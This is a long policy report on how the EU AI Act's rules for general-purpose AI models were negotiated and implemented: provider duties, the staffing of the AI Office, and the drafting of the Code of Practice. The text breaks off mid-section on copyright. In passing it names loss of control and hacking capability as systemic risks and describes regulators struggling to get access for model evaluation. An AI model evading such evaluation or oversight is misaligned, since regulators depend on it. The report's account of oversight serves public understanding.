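# Implementing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, 2024 to 2026

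## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished applications, and are stricter for riskier uses. The law bans social scoring and sets heavy requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software for recruitment or lending. Chatbot makers have to do little more than be transparent with users. The rules do not cover spam filters and video games.

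Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether for money or free of charge. All providers have a basic set of duties, and providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have additional ones. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), a study of EU, Chinese and American policy, describes these rules as a "parallel governance track" beside the older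 classification by risk.

### How models entered a law about applications

That second track was a late addition. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that the Act was originally about applications only, and that lawmakers decided to cover the underlying technology after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A scheme that grades uses by risk does not obviously fit a product without a particular use. The same language model can draft a poem or rank job applicants, and its maker may never learn how it is used.

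The European Parliament responded with a demanding list of duties. In May 2023, its committees voted 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, for what a Parliament press release that month, *AI Act*, called tailor-made regimes for general-purpose AI and "foundation models". The latter was the usual term at the time for what the final law calls general-purpose AI models. The full Parliament followed in June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

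The core of Parliament's position was a new Article 28b, available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Before release, every provider of a foundation model would have had to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, for instance with the help of independent experts. It would also have had to use only training data it had examined for suitability and bias, run a quality management system, design the model to save energy and register it in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have had to disclose that content was AI-generated, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. The same core duties would have applied to small developers as to OpenAI, including for models released under an open-source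 licence.

By autumn 2023 the negotiators had moved towards a graduated approach. Parliament and Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, wanted stricter rules only for "high-impact" models, including adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards. The talks broke down over this plan on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy refused any binding rules for foundation models.

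Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper on 18 November 2023. They argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes their proposal for models, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing how a model works, its capabilities and its limits, and a governance body could check them. There would be no sanctions at first. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), penalties would come only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper analysis of the failures.

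The governments did not hide that industrial policy was part of their motive. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe must regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". *Comparative Global AI Regulation* notes that Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied to exempt open-source developers such as the French company Mistral. Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), attributed the joint paper to pressure from Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha.

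Bareis also made the main argument against the paper. Many applications rest on a few models, so a security gap or bias in one model spreads to all the products that other companies build on it. Regulating only the applications would shift the cost of compliance from the largest developers to the thousands of firms and public agencies downstream. He also doubted that a rule without any sanction could be called mandatory. The disagreement is about who can control a given risk. The three governments had a reasonable case for harms that depend on context, such as unfair rejection of job applicants, because the employer's use of the tool matters a great deal. Their case is much weaker when the danger is already in the model at release, because the company building on it usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model.

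Parliament reacted angrily to the paper. One of its officials, speaking anonymously, told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war." The Commission then offered a compromise. *AI Act at risk* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, concluded that the compromise kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. The Spanish presidency still would not go beyond codes of conduct at a meeting on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Members of Parliament suggested sorting models by criteria that officials could update as the technology changed.

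Negotiators settled the question during the first 22 hours of the final round, on 6 and 7 December, and reached the full deal on the night of 8 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out*, written during the talks, placed the outcome close to the Commission's compromise. But after the deal, Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed".

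The adopted text, of which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) is an unofficial plain-text copy, partly supports both judgements. Binding duties survived, backed by fines, so the three governments lost on that central point. But most of Article 28b was dropped for most models. Chapter V requires no quality management system and no registration by providers, and the duties to assess and reduce risks apply only to the top tier. Open-source developers gained an exemption. Parliament had wanted the AI Office, the new supervisor, to be an independent EU body, but the Act makes it a function of the Commission. Only the training-data summary was expanded, from copyrighted works to all the content used. The codes the governments proposed became codes of practice, and the documentation duties include much of what they had wanted on a model card. Their wish for a start without sanctions was partly met, since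 fines on model providers begin a year after the duties.

### The two tiers

Article 53 sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The first is to keep technical documentation of how the model was trained and tested and how it performed in evaluations. The provider must keep this documentation up to date for regulators and give it to the AI Office on request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that it includes the model's architecture, the computing resources and the energy consumption. The Act thus addresses Parliament's concern with energy here by requiring providers to keep records.

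Second, the provider must give companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. This duty links Chapter V to the rest of the Act. A firm that sells a recruitment tool built on someone else's model is itself the provider of a high-risk AI system, and it cannot document that system properly without facts that only the model's developer holds. The model provider must supply this information without being asked, unlike the regulators' file, but may protect its trade secrets.

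Third, the provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under the 2019 copyright directive, rights holders can reserve their works against text and data mining, and the provider must be able to detect and respect these reservations, including through state-of-the-art technologies. Fourth, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office. The other three duties do not require the provider to publish anything.

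Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before releasing a model. The representative keeps the technical documentation available for ten years. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties and do not have to appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

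artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition of systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies using the model. Since this cannot be measured directly, Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy, and a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission may change the threshold or designate a model on other grounds, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that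 it will. The provider may argue that the model is an exception, but it bears the burden of showing this. The Commission must keep a public list of the models in this tier.

Article 55 then adds four further duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
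- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act began as a law about applications, and two of its provisions still reflect that. First, it defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Chapter V applies this term to models without adapting it. Second, Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, and Article 52 can require notification before training is finished. The 2024 text therefore leaves open to argument how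 much a company owes the regulator for a model it is still testing in-house.

### Why the detail went to a code

The Act states all these duties briefly. Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model to the state of the art, but specifies no test or passing grade. The requirements for "adequate" cybersecurity and a "sufficiently detailed" summary are equally open to interpretation. The legislators had reason to leave these details open, since the technology had changed enough to require a new chapter in the more than three years between the Commission's proposal and final adoption.

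Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice. *Recital 116*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the codes should reflect the state of the art and a diverse set of perspectives. The AI Office organises the drafting. It may invite all providers of general-purpose models and the national authorities to take part, while civil society, academia and other companies "may support the process", a somewhat weaker role. At a minimum, a code should specify how providers keep their documentation current, how detailed the training-data summary must be, which kinds of systemic risk exist, and how to assess and manage them in proportion to their severity and probability. The AI Office can have a code revised without going back to Parliament and the Council, and it has committed, in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, to a review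 at least every two years.

The legislators set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could use implementing acts to set common rules that would bind all providers. Companies that disliked the idea of a code therefore had some reason to help write one they could accept.

In mid-November 2023, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said that leaving the model rules to later implementing acts and a future AI body might break the deadlock, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The final text does delegate, though less than he feared. The joint paper of France, Germany and Italy had proposed a code in place of legal duties, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act bind providers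 whether or not they sign a code, which is one way to prove that they have met those duties. A code is weaker proof than a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Compliance with such a standard creates a legal presumption of conformity, whereas a code is only something providers can "rely on" until a standard exists.

A provider that does not follow a code of practice must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Act does not define adequate means, so in practice the company has to devise its own methods and convince the Commission that they are good enough. The same applies to a company that accepts only part of a code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code of Practice published in July 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI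 Code of Practice* (2025) says it must therefore show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

### The original calendar

The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but Chapter V took effect a year earlier, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 113*. Article 101, which contains the fines for model providers, did not take effect early.

| Date | What happens |
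|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force; no duties on models yet |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to providers of newly released general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including through fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For a year, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce with fines. Because of the last date, providers had two years to bring a model released on 1 August 2025 into compliance, but a model released a day later had to comply immediately.

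### Five questions for measuring later changes

The code, the Commission's guidelines, an amending law and the first enforcement steps have since clarified what these articles mean. The easiest way to see whether each kept to the 2024 text, tightened it or loosened it is to compare them on five points: who is covered, what they must do, who checks compliance, what the penalties are and when the rules apply.

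National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules for AI systems, but Marcelin stresses that the Commission alone supervises and enforces the rules for models. Fines for breaking the rules for models follow the general level that Agence Europe reported from the December 2023 deal.

| Question | Answer in the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Any provider placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based |
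| What must they do? | Document the model, inform companies building on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data; with systemic risk, also evaluate, mitigate, report incidents and secure the model |
| Who checks? | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| When does it apply? | From 2 August 2025 for new models and 2 August 2027 for older ones, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

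## Setting up and staffing the AI Office

Under the 2024 text, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, through the AI Office. It set up the Office before Parliament and the Council had formally adopted the Act, citing the need to start preparing for the law. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) came less than seven weeks after negotiators reached a deal on the Act. It took effect on 21 February 2024, more than five months before the Act entered into force.

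The Office is part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy, and follows that department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. A few weeks before the Commission adopted the decision setting up the Office, a draft obtained by Euractiv gave it a separate budget line, and it was uncertain whether the Office would have political objectives of its own, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*. The adopted decision was more modest, requiring DG CONNECT to find the officials among its own staff and funding other employees and operations from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

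The decision requires the Office to implement the Act, which includes developing tests for models, watching for unforeseen risks, investigating possible infringements and helping the Commission prepare its decisions. The Office must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness.

### Units and leadership

The Commission presented the Office on 29 May 2024, with Lucilla Sioli as its head. Sioli, an EU official since 1997, was already the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. Kroet (2024) described the Office in Euronews as a restructuring of an existing unit, with five departments. Kilian Gross took over regulation and compliance, Cécile Huet AI and robotics, Martin Bailey AI for societal good, and Małgorzata Nikowska innovation and policy coordination. The Commission later added a sixth unit, for health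 and life science (European Commission, *European AI Office*).

The two posts closest to the supervision of advanced models, head of the AI safety unit and lead scientific adviser, remained empty. In June 2024 the Commission was expected to announce both appointments that summer, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported in December 2025 that the safety job had gone to Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy. The unit therefore had no appointed head while outside experts were writing the Code of Practice, or when the duties for models began to apply in August 2025. The adviser did not arrive until July 2026.

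### Political control

The Office investigates, but the Commission imposes the fines. This means the commissioners who approve a penalty for a model provider also deal with the provider's home government on trade and other matters. During the negotiations on the Act, Parliament had wanted an independent EU body. Independence became an issue again in December 2025, when member states asked whether the Office would be independent enough for the new tasks the Digital Omnibus was to give it.

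The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, gives the Commission's reply. The Commission argued that no agency was necessary because it already enforces competition law and the EU's other digital laws from within its own departments. It added that the Act's independence requirements apply to the national authorities that member states designate. The AI Office has the powers of such an authority but is not one, so the requirements do not apply to it. This answers the legal question but leaves open whether a supervisor with the same powers should have the same protection.

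There are better arguments for keeping the Office where it is. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points to the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce, some with too few staff and inconsistent results. Central enforcement avoids this. The Office is also in the same department as the officials who supervise the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act, which increasingly concerns the same companies as the AI Act. A new agency would have needed its own founding law and probably would not have been ready by 2025.

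One argument against housing the AI Office in the Commission is that it exposes the office to outside pressure. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, recalls that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay a high price. A commissioner has to weigh such a threat in a way that the head of an independent agency does not. However, the Commission did announce that fine, even though it is politically led.

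The AI Office both helps AI companies and supervises them. In July 2026, about two weeks before its enforcement powers began, it published advice from more than 100 experts on how Europe could become more competitive in advanced AI (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*, 2026). Staff who know the industry well may supervise it better, but the same managers have to decide how much effort goes into each role. Roughly half the Office's employees work outside the two units that deal with regulation and safety.

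National governments have worried instead that the Commission would gain too much power. In early 2026, the Council's negotiators used their revision of the Omnibus to restrict the Office's new role, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

### Counting the staff

When the Commission launched the AI Office in May 2024, it planned a staff of 140 and still had to recruit about 80 of them. It has reached that number, though more slowly than it hoped. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported a plan to hire another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to more than 160. In late July 2026 the Office still had only 145.

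Only some of the AI Office's staff work on the Act. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who was campaigning for a larger Office, counted about 30 people working on the Act's implementation. For mid-2026, the source is a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, summarised by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

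| Date | Whole Office | Staff on the Act or on safety | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 60, with 140 planned | not given | Kroet |
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 on the Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | not given | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | more than 140 | over 40 in AI safety | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | 145 | 34 in regulation and compliance, 38 in AI safety | Soares |

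The last row comes from a Commission official and is the most precise. The safety unit's figure of 38 is slightly below Virkkunen's "over 40", perhaps because staff left or because the two counts treat temporary staff differently.

The press reported lower figures in the same week. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. That must be the AI safety unit, since the official's figure for it was 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement". Her number is close to the size of either unit alone, but the regulation and compliance unit also does enforcement work, and the two units together have 72 people. Some of them work on other parts of the Act, such as guidance on high-risk AI systems, so the number who supervise models is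 probably between 38 and 72.

The number 38 also appears in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press report of 31 July, which said the EU was adding that many people to the Office to begin monitoring AI companies. These people had not been hired. The figure comes from the financial statement that the Commission attached to its Omnibus proposal in November 2025 (the Council of the EU keeps a copy). The Commission estimated that its new tasks would take 53 full-time staff. It could move 15 from existing work and would need 38 more. The new tasks concern AI systems, so filling the posts will not add 38 supervisors of models.

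In July 2026 the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to apply by 8 September for about 40 contract posts during 2027. The Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the hiring, depending on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission (2026) also advertised that month for an administrative assistant, whose main tasks might include helping to organise the recruitment.

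Funding was also uncertain. The Commission estimated that its new tasks would cost about €11.9 million extra over 2026 and 2027, and it planned to take most of this from the Digital Europe Programme. For 2027, it planned to use the part of the programme that funds artificial intelligence. In its position on the 2027 budget, the Council of the EU (2026) then proposed cutting about €1 billion from planned commitments across several headings, including the one that contains Digital Europe.

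### Why hiring is slow

Pay is one reason the AI Office has had difficulty hiring. It has advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to the publication Transformer, while the leading AI companies offer experienced engineers many times as much. Hiring also takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

The field of candidates is also narrow. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI experts is very small, and that many have left for the United States or for cities such as London and Paris. The 2026 call kept the citizenship rule and offered one-year contracts, which the Commission may extend up to six years in total.

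The Office has nonetheless recruited some well-qualified people. The Commission hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. At least two people left the Office for the British institute in 2025.

### Expertise from outside

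The Act makes up for some of this by giving the Office advisers, the most important of which are the 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" when it believes that a model poses a systemic risk. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but it gives the Commission a ground for evaluating the model. The Office may appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation, so it can use specialists without employing them permanently.

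The panel was slow to start. It had only "recently" held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026, a year after the duties for models took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. By November, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

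The Advisory Forum represents interested parties, including industry, small firms, academia and civil society. It can advise but cannot issue alerts. The Commission stopped taking applications in September 2025, and the following April civil society groups were still protesting in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The Forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata.

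The Office also works with external evaluators to test models. Christoph considers the supply of people qualified to assess the most advanced models even thinner than the Office's own staff. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the Office and its contractors had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which had caused alarm because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had by then offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Virkkunen responded that providers would have to grant access once the Office's powers took effect in August.

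The lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is a professor of computer science at Oxford who studies the safety, verification and control of AI systems. The European Commission has asked him to support the testing and evaluation of models. His experience with verification, which means proving mathematically that a system will behave within set limits, is useful for judging companies' safety claims, although current language models are far too large and irregular for most such proofs.

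### Is it enough?

In the Omnibus financial statement, the Commission wrote that its staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". It was arguing for more posts, but the wording also implies that it had enough staff to supervise general-purpose models. In the same statement, the Commission described its staff as fully occupied with the Act but proposed moving 15 of them to other tasks. If both are true, some existing work will get less attention.

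Outside judgements of the staffing are harsher. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The Office now has less than half that number if all 72 people in the two units are counted, and less than a quarter if only the safety unit is. In 2024 Voss called for more than 200 people to implement the Act. In May 2026 he and four other members of Parliament, from different groups, wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources did not seem to be growing in line with its tasks.

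The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, could draw on years of experience in competition cases. It opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The comparison is imperfect, but the AI Office has a smaller team and a newer law, so it is unlikely to be faster.

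The UK's AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and started with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the AI Office. The institute studies and tests advanced AI models but does not have to enforce a law, so it needs no lawyers to prepare cases against companies. It can also hire people of nearly any nationality. Comparing technical staff is fairer than comparing totals, and the Office's whole safety unit is less than half the size of the institute's technical team.

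The gap matters because most of what the Office knows about a model comes from the company that made it. In a November 2026 open letter, which Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' statements, for example about computing power and test results. Repeating a company's tests takes more skilled staff than reading its documents, as well as computers to run the models on.

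### Where to use a small staff

Touzet concluded from the numbers that the Office should concentrate on the few providers that develop the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because nothing visible had happened. She expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years", which is another reason to focus on a few providers.

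The division of powers supports her argument. No national authority can demand an evaluation of a model, so if the Office does not examine OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, no other regulator in the EU will. National authorities can, however, investigate discrimination by a recruitment tool.

The objection is that fundamental rights would always come last. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of Parliament who had worked on the Act made a similar complaint in a letter in spring 2025, when a draft of the Code made it voluntary for companies to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. A decision on how to use the Office's staff can have the same effect. The Next Web lists four systemic risks from the Commission's guidance: biological attacks, loss of control, cyber offence and large-scale manipulation. The Commission's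 announcement of 31 July 2026 also names threats to fundamental rights, as does the Act.

Concentrating on the top developers also leaves out providers below the systemic-risk threshold. Authors and publishers benefit little from those providers' copyright and training-data duties if nobody checks compliance.

Touzet's case was strongest under the original rules, when national authorities dealt with most AI systems. The Omnibus has made the Office responsible for systems from the same company as the underlying model, including the best-known chatbots. The Office now also handles complaints that such a chatbot discriminates against its users, and until the new posts are filled, most of the staff for this work have to come from those already working on the Act.

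## Drafting the Code of Practice, September 2024 to July 2025

The AI Office's first large task was to organise the drafting of the Code of Practice, for which the Act allowed nine months. The Office left the writing to outsiders. It invited participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September. According to the European Commission's page on the drafting process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the attendees included model providers, companies that build on the models, industry bodies, civil society, rights holders and academics.

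The Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a copyright lawyer, led the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher, led the group on identifying and assessing systemic risks. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on governance inside companies. Eight vice-chairs assisted them. The selection criteria included having no financial interests.

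In each round, the chairs published a draft, participants commented in writing and at online meetings, and the chairs revised the text. The first two drafts drew 354 and 336 written responses. Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops, starting on 23 October 2024, because the Commission considered them the Code's main addressees.

| Text | Published | Comments due | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
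| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 22 measures, many still in outline |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | more detailed measures, with performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 2 commitments for all providers, 16 more for models with systemic risk |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | none | 12 commitments in three chapters |

The November draft was incomplete, and the chairs included boxes of unresolved questions, such as whether outside testing before release might sometimes be counterproductive. They planned to add key performance indicators, which would show whether a company had met each measure. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register about the December draft, said such indicators created perverse incentives and distracted from real safety. The chairs dropped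 them in March and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

### Which risks a company must assess

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not list them, so the Code's list largely decides what a company has to test for. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six:

- offensive cyber capabilities;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
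- loss of control over autonomous models;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

Companies could add other risks, such as large-scale privacy infringements. The list did not include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse or AI-generated intimate images made without consent, and the chairs asked participants how to treat them.

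*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, reports that in December the chairs split the risks into a mandatory group, which still included discrimination, and a weaker group of "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft then asked EU governments, in identical words, to move discrimination to the optional group, according to confidential papers seen by the investigators. The chairs moved it in March, so a company now had to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

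The optional group had become very broad by then. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes entries on critical infrastructure, freedom of expression, privacy and child sexual abuse material. The two companies' identical wording shows that they coordinated or used a common source, perhaps a trade association's text, but not that they persuaded the chairs, who had their own reasons.

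The chairs wrote in an explainer on the March draft that they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks many companies already had. Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the child-rights group 5Rights, the free-speech group Article 19 and the think tank Pour Demain, replied in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to Commissioner Virkkunen. They pointed out that only one of the company frameworks the chairs had cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material, which made existing practice a poor guide to what the law required.

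The letter's signatories also responded to the argument that companies building finished products should assess harms such as discrimination because those harms arise in the products. They said that the Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, whatever duties others have, and that the way a developer trains a model affects these harms. This repeated the 2023 dispute over whether to regulate models or applications, which the Act had supposedly settled.

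The hardest disagreement was over the Act's definition of systemic risk. The chairs' list followed the part of the definition that requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination does not obviously qualify, because small models can discriminate too. Critics relied on the part that names fundamental rights and considers a model's reach, since a biased model can do more harm when hundreds of millions of people use it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) added that Recital 110 gives harmful bias and loss of privacy as examples. This supports the critics' case but does not settle it, because recitals guide interpretation and are not binding.

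Negotiators of the Act sided with the critics. In March 2025, Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council, joined the seven current and former members of Parliament in their letter of protest to Virkkunen. They asked her to reject the Code if it did not reflect what they had agreed.

Microsoft drew the opposite conclusion from the same definition. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it asked the chairs to make manipulation optional as well, arguing that this risk depends on context and on how a company builds a model into a product. Microsoft's entry in the German lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), shows that it sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on 8 April, nine days after the chairs stopped taking written comments. Germany has a seat on the AI Board, the body of member states that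 would have to assess the finished Code. Microsoft's request is awkward for the chairs because it is hard to explain why manipulation is specific to the most capable models if discrimination is not.

The chairs kept manipulation on the mandatory list. The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists it with cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but no longer has separate entries for discrimination and the automation of AI research. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the types they must consider include risks to fundamental rights. This improves on the March draft, but companies still judge whether such a risk is systemic, so the improvement depends on how closely the AI Office examines those judgements.

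### Outside evaluation before release

In November the chairs proposed that companies "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", carried out by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators. They did not say how much testing was sufficient. The industry paper on the December draft objected to "mandatory third-party risk assessments" on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) nevertheless kept the commitment to outside assessment before release, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe".

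The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, thought the chairs had considerably weakened the safeguards since November, except in this provision, where the March text made it harder for companies to exempt themselves.

Microsoft wanted outside assessment to be optional. It cited Recital 114, which lets providers test internally or externally as appropriate, and noted that there were few expert assessors and no agreed standards for judging their work. The legal point is sound, since nothing in Article 55 requires outside assessment, but it matters less for a code that companies can decline to sign.

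Microsoft proposed instead to encourage outside assessment only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors. Large developers could almost always have claimed to have the expertise, so the rule would have applied mainly to smaller companies, while the makers of the most capable models continued to test their own.

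To address the shortage of assessors, the think tank interface proposed requiring outside assessment by default and exempting a company only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. New evaluation firms would then know they had a market. The final text is similar. Companies must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed, or unless they cannot find anyone suitable despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days.

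The dispute over the risk list affected this commitment too. The civil society letter noted that under the March draft, outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had identified, so a company that did not select discrimination would not need to have it assessed externally.

### Copyright

The companies fought hardest over copyright. A staff member at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the companies' resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The employers' federation BusinessEurope called the copyright chapter "make or break".

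The November draft contained three copyright measures. First, a company would adopt a copyright policy, including "reasonable copyright due diligence" before it acquired a dataset from someone else and reasonable steps to stop products built on its model from generating infringing output. Second, when it collected material from the web, it would make sure it had lawful access, respect owners' reservations of rights, take reasonable steps to avoid pirate sites, and follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automated crawlers should leave alone. Third, it would publish how it handled reservations and tell the AI Office, on request, where its training data came from.

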